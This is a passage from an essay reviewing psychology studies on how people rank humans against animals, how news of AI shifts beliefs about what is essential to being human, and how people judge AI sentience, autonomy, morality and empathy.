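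An experimenter questioned the American children directly, while the American adults answered online, which may have affected how candid or careful they were. Children may also prefer to treat any two options equally. But the Spanish children rarely said that they couldn't decide, and a third of them chose the equally smart monkey, which that preference doesn't explain. Another study found a similar difference between children and adults in Poland. Nobody has yet shown whether the difference exists outside Western countries.

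### Feeling and reasoning

In *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people favoured humans over chimpanzees more strongly when encouraged to rely on reason rather than emotion, which suggests that the preference is not only a gut reaction. They told some participants that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions and encouraged them to rely on it, and they told others the same about reason. In the first experiment, 660 Americans then chose whether to help a human or a highly intelligent chimpanzee, or whether to help a dog or a pig. On a seven-point scale, preference for the human was 6.42 in the reason group and 5.97 in the emotion group. The reason group had a weaker preference for dogs over pigs (5.23) than the emotion group (6.15).

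The same pattern appeared when 508 people said how they would divide $100 between two charities. Those relying on reason allocated $73 to a charity for humans and the rest to one for animals, while those relying on emotion allocated only $55 to humans. When the charities were for dogs and pigs, relying on reason reduced the dogs' share from $74 to $63. The participants were not giving their own money, though Caviola and Capraro call this a more realistic test.

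The researchers' explanation is that people favor the being they like more when thinking emotionally, and the one they believe has higher moral status when thinking deliberately. In the charity experiment, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought that humans should matter more morally. They liked dogs much more than pigs but thought that the two should matter almost equally. Liking was the better predictor of donations among participants told to use emotion, while beliefs about moral status were the better predictor among those told to use reason. A third experiment, with 435 people, replicated the main results, but its participants said that they liked humans more than chimpanzees, elephants and pigs. Whether people appear to like animals as much as humans therefore depends on which animals the researchers name and how they word the question.

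Participants may also have inferred from the instructions what answer to give. Someone asked to be emotional, for example, might guess that the researchers expect sympathy for the chimpanzee. Caviola and Capraro partly address this concern. They found that among people who received no instruction, those who said they had thought deliberately also favoured humans more, though such people may differ in other ways.

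These results suggest that many adults give humans priority out of a considered moral belief and not merely by reflex. They don't show where the belief comes from, since people can use reasoning to defend what they already want to do as well as to question it. But participants told to use reason moved the moral status of pigs closer to that of dogs, which pork eaters reasoning purely out of self-interest would have little motive to do. They may have found this easy because nobody had mentioned food, and because raising pigs to the level of dogs still leaves both far below humans.

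In 2012, Brock Bastian and his colleagues reported that likening animals to humans increased moral concern for animals, while likening humans to animals did not. Both comparisons describe the same resemblance, so a person who judged animals only by their abilities should respond to both in the same way. One possible reason they don't is that only the first comparison prompts people to extend to animals the regard they already have for humans. This would fit the evidence that people respond to group membership as well as to abilities. Arguments from similarity may therefore persuade people for reasons other than the facts presented.

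### The animals people eat

Studies usually use pigs to test whether self-interest affects these judgements, because most participants eat them. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan (2016) varied how intelligent pigs, tapirs and an invented animal seemed. This affected the moral standing that people gave to the tapirs and the invented animal, but not to the pigs. People seem to set aside the principle that more intelligent animals matter more when it would count against their own diet.

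However, people may have resisted the information about pigs because pigs are familiar, rather than because people eat them. A familiar animal that people don't eat, such as the horse in many countries, would be a better comparison. Varying whether people expect to eat the animal would be better still, because the animal could then stay the same.

Self-interest may lead people to lower their estimate of an animal's mind. Research reviewed by Caviola et al., for example, found that people deny the capacity to suffer more to food animals than to pets. Or people may accept that an animal is clever but give that no weight, as Piazza and Loughnan's participants appear to have done with pigs. In Wilks and colleagues' boat experiments, adults and children rated the animals' minds alike, which is evidence against lower estimates as the reason the two groups differ. But the adults could still have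 learned to ignore what they know about pigs at the same time as they learned that people eat them.

Self-interest also can't fully explain why people put humans first. Nobody eats Atlans or experiments on them, yet more than half of participants still favoured humans over them. Adults also saved people over dogs, which few Americans eat, nearly as often as over pigs. Self-interest and habit could matter most in explaining the further gap between an Atlan and an equally clever monkey. Unlike Atlans, monkeys are already caged and used in laboratories, so admitting that a monkey's abilities count would cast doubt on something people do.

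## How news of AI changes what people call essential to being human

People may also want to see humans as special, and clever machines threaten that view. Psychologists developed social identity theory to explain rivalry between human groups, but it also predicts how people might protect their view of humans as special. It holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to differ from others. When another group comes to resemble theirs, they may feel a distinctiveness threat, the sense that their group is losing what sets it apart.

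People who feel this threat can try to compete with the rival, though few would expect to beat a computer at arithmetic. They can also change their minds about which qualities matter, a response psychologists call social creativity. If a machine can reason, they might decide that reasoning is less important to being human than they had thought, or that love is more important. Two teams of psychologists have looked for both changes, and each found only one.

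### Love rises, logic stays put

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. As Simmons recounts, they noticed that people discussing such milestones often turned to what AI still couldn't do. After each new advance, Monin also heard people object that the machine was only mimicking and matching patterns, though humans learn by imitation too.

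Two psychologists published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023. They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of twenty human attributes. People rated humans as more capable of all twenty, but the gap was small for ten and large for the other ten.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
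| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

"Distinctive" here means distinctive compared with AI. Most people would say that a dog has desires and can feel happy, so the right-hand column is not a list of uniquely human traits in Haslam's sense.

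In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect. They had also expected the AI article to lower ratings of the shared attributes, but it didn't. Santoro told Simmons that even if humans are no longer the best at logic, participants "didn't say logic is less central to human nature."

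Three more experiments tested other explanations. One examined whether anthropomorphism explained the result, since reading about any non-human thing in human terms might make people think about human qualities. Another examined whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. In the last, participants learned only that AI was improving. Monin says that ratings of the distinctive attributes rose every time the researchers mentioned advances in AI. Guessing may still have contributed to the effect, because the experiment on it addressed only whether it could explain the whole effect.

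These ratings may have risen because the article changed what participants were comparing humans with, rather than because they felt threatened. In Enock and colleagues' ratings, rationality set humans apart from animals but not from robots, and someone who has just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean what distinguishes humans from AI. Readers of the tree article have no reason to make that comparison. If the changed comparison fully explains the rise, it should fade once people stop thinking about AI, and an article reporting that AI had stalled should raise the ratings as much as one reporting a revolution. If threat is responsible, news of a stall should have much less effect.

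The trait list also reflects what people believed at a particular time. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. People who have since exchanged jokes with a chatbot may be less sure that a sense of humour is distinctively human. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who use these tools every day still feel threatened by advances in AI or have become used to them.

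Monin suspects that constant news about AI is already producing the effect throughout society, which would make a repeat of the experiment today harder to interpret. If he is right, the news would already have raised the ratings of love and personality among people who read about trees, and the two groups might hardly differ. A failure to find a difference could therefore mean that the effect has vanished or that everyone now shows it. Comparing average ratings with those from before ChatGPT would help to distinguish these explanations.

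### Robots that plan and communicate

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the change that Santoro and Monin had expected but did not find. The team at Beijing Normal University ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, with 240 people, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Spot were still in their infancy, and a third group read nothing.

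Participants then rated whether seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, were "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 (for robots) to 7 (for humans). The abilities were based on the agency dimension of Gray and colleagues' mind survey. The average was 4.65 among people who had read about highly capable robots, 5.20 among those who had read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who had read nothing. Compared with reading nothing, only reading about highly capable robots reliably changed the score.

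The second experiment, with 350 people, repeated the comparison between capable and limited robots and added abilities from the experience dimension, such as having desires and emotions. Reading about capable robots again lowered the score for agency, this time by 0.42 points, but it didn't affect the score for experience. In contrast, Santoro and Monin's participants had raised their scores for feeling and kept their scores for thinking the same.

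Xu and colleagues propose distinctiveness threat as the cause. They measured it by asking how far participants agreed with three statements, including that the development of robots blurs the boundary between humans and machines. Agreement averaged 5.10 out of 7 among those who had read about capable robots and 4.09 among the others. But judging by the coefficients in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, this difference accounts for only about a fifth of the fall in agency's score. The statements are also an imperfect measure of threat, since someone enthusiastic about robots could agree with all three without feeling threatened.

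A third experiment, with 330 people, was designed to change participants' sense of threat directly. Everyone read about the progress of robots. Some then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had humanlike agency, while others read that it was not, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. The first group gave agency a lower score, as the theory predicts, though the standardised difference was only about half as large as in the second experiment. This is some evidence that threat causes the change. However, the two texts also made different claims about what robots can do, so participants may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had read, without feeling threatened.

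### Why the experiments disagree

Xu and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the choice of traits. They say earlier studies tested features that people had long thought humans share with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. Nobody based their idea of humanity on these traits, so ratings of these traits had little room to fall. This explanation is plausible for half of Santoro and Monin's list, but the list also includes language, logic and memory. People have called language and logic marks of humanity for centuries, and learning about AI didn't lower the ratings of either.

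Santoro and Monin grouped morality with the attributes distinctive to humans, whose ratings rose, while Xu and colleagues followed the mind survey and grouped it under agency, whose score fell. These group averages don't show whether participants in the Beijing experiments thought morality less essential to humans after reading about chatbots. Their ratings of the seven agency abilities were only moderately consistent with one another, so the rating for planning could have fallen while the rating for morality stayed the same.

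The difference between robots and AI in general probably explains little, since the capable "robots" that Xu and colleagues gave as examples were chatbots. The difference in comparison groups matters more. Santoro and Monin compared people who had read about AI with people who had not, while both groups in Xu and colleagues' second experiment read about machines. Xu and colleagues suggest that any mention of machines may make feeling seem more essential, which would have raised the ratings for experience in both groups. If so, the AI effect is more likely to come from having machines in mind than from learning how good they are.

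Culture and timing could also matter, but nobody can separate their effects with these data. All of Xu and colleagues' participants were Chinese, and they answered after chatbots had become familiar, which may have made it easier to believe claims that machines can plan and think. The researchers say their result needs testing in other cultures.

The conflict most likely comes from how the questions were worded. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, without mentioning anything else. Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who thinks planning is equally vital to both should choose 4, the midpoint of the scale. If a description of capable robots persuades someone that planning is vital to robots too, her answer will move from, say, 6 towards 4, even though she still thinks it just as vital to humans. The lowest average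 in the first experiment, 4.65, was still on the human side of the midpoint.

Other work has found that the form of a question affects how people compare humans with AI. Jacobs reports in *Artificial minds and real beliefs* that people preferred human art to AI art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they rated each separately. This finding makes the explanation more credible but doesn't confirm it, because choosing a picture is very different from judging human nature. Researchers could settle the matter by asking the same participants both questions. If the form of the question is responsible, reading about capable robots should lower the comparative score for planning but leave the other rating unchanged.

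### How language can stop being unique and stay essential

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked whether people see traits as unique to humans, which neither team above did. Participants rated their own agency and experience, and how uniquely human each is, before and after seeing responses from a language model. Afterwards they rated themselves higher on both but thought both less unique to humans. Part of this change could come from answering the same questions twice. But adolescents who use AI more and are more inclined to anthropomorphise also tend to see agency and experience as less uniquely human, though this association can't show which causes which.

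The result for experience is more surprising than the result for agency, because most people think AI can reason but not feel. But Jacobs also found in experiments that people attribute agency and some experience to a wide range of robots and AI systems. Loneliness predicted how much experience, but not how much agency, people attributed to language models, and its link with experience depended on how familiar people were with the models. So some people may already think that humans share feeling with machines, which would conflict with how Santoro and Monin's participants classified it.

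Language shows how all these results could be true together. Suppose a woman believes that only humans can hold a conversation, and then spends an evening talking to a chatbot. If a psychologist asks her to rate how unique language is to humans, her rating should fall, as ratings did in Jacobs and colleagues' study. If he asks how essential language is to being human, she has no reason to change her rating, which agrees with Santoro and Monin's finding that shared attributes kept their importance. People still use language to make promises, argue and bring up children, and someone who grew up without it would still have missed a large part of human life. If he asks how much more essential language is for humans than for robots, her rating may well fall, since a chatbot would be useless without language. Xu and colleagues found such a fall for agency.

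### Machines that seem to understand feelings

None of these experiments asked participants how anyone ought to be treated, so they can't show whether a new idea of human nature affects moral concern or beliefs about moral status. Kim and McGill (2024) come closer in *AI-induced dehumanization*, where they studied how people would treat employees after learning about machines with social and emotional skills.

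Kim and McGill base their explanation on a familiar effect: thinking about one example can change how people judge a whole category. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less. Kim and McGill propose that a machine with emotional skills seems human enough to affect people's idea of humans in the same way. People still think the machine has much less of a mind than a person does, so including it in the category lowers their estimate of the minds of people in general. They call this assimilation, since the ratings of humans move towards those of machines.

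In the first of five main studies, participants watched a humanoid robot called Atlas either dance to music or run an obstacle course. Those who watched it dance saw more of a mind in it. They also gave more support to three changes to working conditions: giving factory workers shakes instead of meals, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with wristbands. Later studies used written descriptions of AI and asked participants directly how human people seemed. The table gives the main results of four of the studies.

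| Study | What participants rated or chose | After the more emotional machine | After the less emotional machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (195 people) | Support for the harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 2 (451 people), ordinary robot | Lack of humanity in people, from 1 to 7 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| 2, robot with superhuman vision | Lack of humanity in people, from 1 to 7 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
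| 4 (280 people) | How human a stranger is, from 0 to 100 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| 4 | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| 5 (331 people) | How human a customer service worker is, from 0 to 100 | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| 5 | Gave a $0.25 bonus to support such workers' mental health | 37% | 50% |

Kim and McGill used a choice of gift cards to test whether participants cared about workers. Participants read an article about dehumanising conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between a card for Amazon and one for Costco. Kim and McGill reasoned that people who saw others as less human would be less troubled by those conditions.

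The differences are modest. In the fourth study, reading about emotionally skilled AI raised machines' scores on the humanness scale by about 14 points and lowered a stranger's by about 6, though the stranger still scored far higher. But the researchers registered all their studies in advance, and the results were similar for robots, chatbots and written predictions about AI.

Some of the descriptions may have affected the results in other ways. In the fourth study, the text about less emotional AI said that machines lack the "intrinsic human empathy" that real companionship needs. Participants who read it might have come to think better of people. If so, the lower score that the other group gave a stranger would not mean that their opinion had fallen. Those who read glowing claims about AI may also have felt warmer towards Amazon as a technology company. In the fifth study, only the text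 about the less emotional assistant mentioned handing customers over to a human operator, which could have encouraged people to donate to such workers.

The third study partly addresses this problem with a more neutral comparison. Each of its 651 participants read about one of three AI services. EmpathicMind was a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, InsightMind diagnosed illnesses and planned treatment, and Mind Pre-check summarised answers to a questionnaire. Participants saw the diagnostic program as having more agency than the questionnaire program but no more experience, and the therapy program as having more of both.

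Only the therapy program, EmpathicMind, made people seem less human. On the seven-point scale, the perceived lack of humanity averaged 3.12 after the description of EmpathicMind, 2.92 after InsightMind and 2.86 after Mind Pre-check, and the last two didn't differ reliably. People evidently did not lower their opinion of humanity just because a machine could reason well. EmpathicMind's effect was clearest in questions about whether people are superficial or cold like robots, and uncertain in questions about whether they lack self-restraint like animals. Warmth is one of Haslam's core human traits, so it makes sense that the machine people count as partly human is the one that appears warm.

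### A robot with X-ray vision

Kim and McGill's second study produced the opposite result for superhuman abilities. Participants again watched the robot either dance or run the course, but some also read that it could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Among these participants, the dancing robot made people seem more human than the running robot did. The researchers suggest that such abilities put the robot so clearly outside the human category that participants compared people with it instead of treating it as one of them.

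This counts against the rival explanation that people thought less of humans because machines outperform them, since a robot with superhuman vision should then have made the effect worse. Threat doesn't explain the results well either, because the pattern remained when Kim and McGill accounted for how threatening participants found the robot. But they note that their robots didn't look very human, and that a more lifelike machine might make people defend the humanity of others.

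X-ray vision is also an unusual way to surpass humans, because no human has it to any degree. An AI system that proves theorems better than any mathematician would surpass humans at something they already do. People might see such a system as an alien intelligence, or as something like an extremely gifted person, and Kim and McGill's theory predicts opposite effects in the two cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will think better of each other as AI becomes more capable.

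Kim and McGill's results are compatible with the AI effect, because Santoro and Monin studied which capacities people consider essential to being human, while Kim and McGill studied how much of those capacities people see in others. After reading an article about AI, someone could believe both that deep feeling is essential to being human and that most strangers don't feel very deeply. People may make an exception for themselves, since Jacobs and colleagues' participants thought more highly of their own minds after seeing a language model's responses. Kim and McGill leave open whether their effect also changes how people see themselves.

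More hopefully, AI could unite people by giving them a common rival. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* proposes that contact with AI strengthens people's identification with humanity, just as another group's presence can strengthen loyalty to one's own. Its evidence is correlational, and identifying with humanity is different from being considerate to a call-centre worker. Experiments lasting a few minutes also can't show the effects of years of daily use. According to *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute project on prolonged use, little is known about how such use shapes people's perceptions of other humans.

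### From human nature to moral concern

Of these studies, only Kim and McGill's measured anything close to moral concern, and only for workers. But a participant who approves of capsule rooms may give workers' interests less weight, or may just think that a small room does them little harm. The researchers didn't ask whether it would be wrong to damage the dancing robot. Other experiments have studied reactions to AI itself, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* found that descriptions of sentience affected those reactions more than descriptions of autonomy did.

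These studies include no evidence about attitudes toward animals, so they can't show whether people care more about orcas as computers improve. The attributes that gained importance include happiness, love and relationships, but also culture, beliefs, morality and spirituality, which many people deny to animals. A reader who comes to see love as most essential to being human may feel closer to orcas, while one who chooses spirituality may feel further from them. Averages over all ten attributes can't show which response is more common.

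## Moral concern for AI systems that seem intelligent or seem to feel

People who come to think that love is more essential to being human than logic may still disagree about how to treat a chatbot. Some may believe that nobody can wrong it because it feels nothing, and others that it deserves some consideration because it thinks. Researchers have studied this question by asking people what kind of minds AI systems have, and by describing imaginary systems that can decide for themselves or can feel. They have also shown people kind messages written by AI and told some of the readers that a person wrote them.

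### How likely people think it is that AI can feel

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. Respondents answered in May 2024, so their answers about the present refer to AI systems at that time. The table shows each group's median answers.

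| Chance that an AI system with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The averages for 2024 were higher than the medians, at 12 per cent for researchers and 16 per cent for the public, because a minority in each group thought it much more likely that AI already had experiences. Some respondents were instead asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent. The median answer was 2050 in both groups, but they could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

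An earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) is compatible with this result, although it seems to show that people credit AI with much more. About two thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some capacity for conscious experience to ChatGPT, meaning they chose a point above the lowest on a 100-point scale. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI has experiences may well avoid the answer that ChatGPT clearly has none, and would then count among the two thirds.

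The public and the researchers disagreed more about what an AI system could do without experiences. Most of the public thought it would need them to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required experiences. Many people, then, treat intelligent performance as a sign of feeling. If they see AI doing a judge's work, they may conclude that it feels, or they may decide that judging never required feeling. Scientists faced a similar choice about toolmaking after Goodall watched a chimpanzee fish for termites.

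Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67 per cent for the public and 65 per cent for researchers. Both figures were far above the probability each group gave to AI having subjective experience in 2024.

Respondents then considered an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience. Large majorities thought it should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. More agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. They were least willing to give it autonomy, political rights such as voting, or a right to energy and updates. Both groups were largely divided on whether its welfare should be protected for its own sake, the question closest to moral status. Support for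 protecting such systems was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

An AI system that people were sure had experiences did no better than a business, though it should have if people granted moral status to whatever they thought could feel. The definition of subjective experience may be part of the reason, because it covers seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. A respondent who imagined a system that sees colours but never suffers had little reason to worry about its welfare. Fear may also have played a part, since 59 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Or people may care less about beings that aren't alive, as the preference for red-blooded aliens in Mazor and colleagues' experiments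 might suggest.

These answers also suggest that people are readier to treat a feeling machine as a moral agent than as a moral patient, though many people's views may be unsettled. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI. They found a continuing dispute over what an AI system is, with views ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". They didn't estimate how many people hold each view, but the dispute is a reason for caution about the percentages above, since a respondent who thinks of a route planner may answer differently from one who thinks of a digital companion.

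### Corion, who decides or feels

Surveys can't show which capacity produces moral concern, because people who think AI can feel may also think it can make its own decisions. Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis separated these two capacities in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults about an imaginary assistant named Corion. In every version, Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

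The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and sets its own goals. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on and spends a long time reading about wind and heat instead of calculating. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion has moods and emotions and feels intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. All participants then read about Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

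Participants rated Corion's mental abilities, including its ability to have feelings and to think analytically. To measure moral consideration, the researchers asked how far participants agreed with statements such as that AIs deserve respect, that damaging them without their consent is wrong, and that fairness applies to them. They also asked whether AI might harm people, including future generations.

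The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, in all four combinations, so some participants read about a Corion that decides for itself but feels nothing, and others about one that feels but can't decide anything. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The figures for the last two experiments are approximations calculated from the test statistics in the paper.

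| Experiment and capacity | Mind seen in Corion | Good treatment of AIs | Fairness towards AIs | Harm expected from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people): autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 (256 people): sentience | 2.14 | 0.24 (uncertain) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 (741 people): autonomy | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.14 (uncertain) | 0.24 |
| 3: sentience | 2.49 | 0.41 | 0.26 | no reliable effect |
| 4 (1,451 people): autonomy | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
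| 4: sentience | 1.97 | 0.28 | 0.24 | no reliable effect |

Sentience made Corion seem to have much more of a mind than autonomy did. Part of this difference comes from the questions, because a participant who has just read that Corion has emotions will naturally agree that it has feelings. The difference was much smaller on the moral questions, which didn't repeat the descriptions. Autonomy affected the moral answers more in the first pair of experiments, sentience affected them more in the third, and the two had nearly equal effects in the fourth.

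According to the paper's abstract, however, sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. When the researchers combined all four experiments, they found a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). But these averages cover seven kinds of response, including how much mind, feeling and autonomy people saw in Corion, so they are weak evidence about moral consideration in particular. It is safer to conclude that both capacities modestly raise moral consideration for AI, and that sentience may raise it slightly more.

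In the fourth and largest experiment, participants gave AIs the least consideration when a Corion could neither feel nor decide for itself. They did not give clearly more when it could do both than when it could do only one. Either capacity alone may be enough for people to see AI as more than equipment, and adding the second may make little difference.

Participants might have felt more strongly about Corion than these modest effects suggest. The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, and none was about whether Corion had been wronged. A participant could have thought the boss's treatment of Corion outrageous and still given low answers because she believed that no real AI was like it. The experiments therefore show how much describing one AI system affects concern for all of them, which is a demanding test.

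In the first experiment, reading that Corion was autonomous raised participants' ratings of its capacity to feel by about 30 points out of 100, though the description did not say whether it had feelings. Some of the extra moral consideration for autonomous AI may therefore have come from a belief that it feels. The last two experiments partly rule out this explanation, because half of the people who read about an autonomous Corion also read that it had no feelings. Autonomy still raised support for treating AIs well in these experiments, but it also slightly raised ratings of Corion's capacity to feel.

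The comparison is the closest that research on AI has come to separating intelligence from feeling, but Corion was equally good at mathematics in every version, and the researchers instead varied whether it chose its own goals. The experiments therefore don't show whether people respond to a machine's impressive reasoning when they see no will behind it. The researchers also defined sentience broadly, since the sentient Corion could sense its surroundings as well as enjoy them. When they asked 100 people in a pilot study to rank the capacities that make up sentience, self-awareness, free will and humanlike intelligence were prominent alongside pain, pleasure and moods.

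With those reservations, people seem to judge AI differently from the imagined creatures in Sytsma and Machery's experiments. Only the capacity to feel counted for monkeys and only agency counted for an alien race, but both made some difference for AI. Any sign that things can go well or badly for a machine may increase people's moral concern for it, because it is neither a familiar animal nor a people with a way of life to lose.

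Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in every experiment that varied it, while sentience did so only in the second. Animals that seem harmful are given lower moral standing, but describing an AI as autonomous raised both moral concern for it and fear of it. That makes sense if people think an AI that chooses its own goals has interests and might pursue them at our expense. Despite raising fear, autonomy never affected support for banning advanced AI. Sentience raised that support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and left it unchanged in the fourth. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's arrival before the third experiment may have changed what people think of when they imagine a sentient machine.

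### Whether a cleverer machine seems a better one

People may also expect an intelligent machine to behave well, which is different from thinking that someone could wrong it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, examined whether people accept what AI theorists call orthogonality, the idea that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are. On this view, a machine's intelligence is little evidence of whether it is good.

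In a pilot study, 331 British participants read either that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human, or that it will never become smart in the way humans are. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much AI will support the ethical values and behaviour that humans agree are important. Those who read the first prediction gave an average rating of 3.20, and the others gave 2.57. Both groups still thought AI would be less moral than an average person.

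A second pilot study, with 374 people, described an invented system called OmegaAI. Half of the participants read that independent experts had confirmed its brilliance at vaccine research, and half read that the experts had found its answers nonsensical. The brilliant OmegaAI scored 3.65 for morality and the other 2.72. In a third pilot study, 362 people rated OmegaAI before and after reading that a breakthrough had made it either much more intelligent or much more moral. Participants again expected OmegaAI to be more moral when it became more intelligent. When it became more moral, they rated it as more intelligent in comparison with a human, but not on the general question about intelligence.

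The results for vaccine research could reflect a halo effect, in which people who are impressed by one quality assume others. The brilliant OmegaAI had found a promising vaccine and lived up to its makers' claims, while the other had made up proteins that don't exist. But a halo effect doesn't explain the first pilot study, in which participants who expected AI to surpass humans trusted it more (3.80 against 3.26) and also considered it more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). A person can hold both opinions without contradiction, thinking that a more intelligent system is more likely to share our values and that the consequences will be worse if it doesn't.

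None of these pilot studies asked whether it would be wrong to mistreat OmegaAI, so they bear on moral concern only indirectly. People show less concern for animals and people who seem harmful. If intelligence makes a machine seem better-natured, it could therefore raise concern for the machine, even among people who are sure it feels nothing. But that may not happen. Earlier research reviewed by Pauketat and colleagues found that people see AI systems such as ChatGPT more as moral agents than as moral patients. A participant may expect OmegaAI to act well, as she would expect of a reliable institution, without seeing any reason to worry about its feelings.

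### What makes a chatbot seem conscious

Participants who read about Corion were told what it could do, but people who talk to a real chatbot have to infer this from what it writes. Kang and colleagues (2025) had 123 people judge how conscious Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, seemed in 99 passages from conversations with it. The model seemed more conscious when it commented on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions, and less so when it mainly displayed knowledge. Participants who frequently used chatbots were more inclined overall to think that the model might be conscious.

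So not every display of intelligence makes a machine seem to have an inner life. Readers may see a well-informed answer as something an encyclopedia could provide, but a chatbot's comment about its own uncertainty suggests that it has a mind. In the alien experiments, passing the mirror test made a species seem much more conscious but had less effect on whom people rescued. A chatbot's reflections on itself might likewise make it seem conscious without making people much more concerned for it, and Kang and colleagues' ratings of consciousness can't show whether this happens.

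All these ratings measure the feelings people attribute to AI, which may differ from any feelings it has. A language model learns from text in which people describe their emotions, so it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has any. Designers can also make a chatbot say "I" more often or express more sympathy, which might make it seem much more conscious without being evidence that it has begun to feel. Pauketat and colleagues warn against making such changes in ways that mislead users about what the system can do.

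People could also fail to recognise an AI system that does have experiences. Such a system might write in the flat style of a manual, perhaps because its makers trained it to, and few users would suspect anything. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public and the AI researchers both gave a median estimate of 60 per cent for the likelihood that we could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. The researchers' low estimate for 2024 is therefore not strong evidence that those systems felt nothing, especially since most of the researchers study machines rather than consciousness.

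### The same words from a person and from a machine

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people value a message of sympathy less when they think AI wrote it. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. People rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

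Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with a different language model as a course project at Stanford. Participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply that they believed either an AI system or another participant was writing. They again found the supposedly human reply more empathic. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations among Zhao's 272 participants, compared with 0.34 in the original study. Both groups rated the replies highly on average, so participants still valued replies they thought AI had written.

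The loss depends on which kind of empathy the message emphasises. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, describes how they prompted the AI system to emphasise different kinds. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is being concerned for the person and wanting to help. People rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them, but they rated replies that emphasised shared feeling or concern as more empathic when they thought a human had. Zhao found a similar pattern, though the replication was too small to rule out a modest loss for understanding as well.

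People thus appear willing to believe that AI understands them, but not that it shares their feelings or cares about them. In the AI effect that Santoro and Monin found, people likewise emphasise feeling and relationships after reading about advances in AI.

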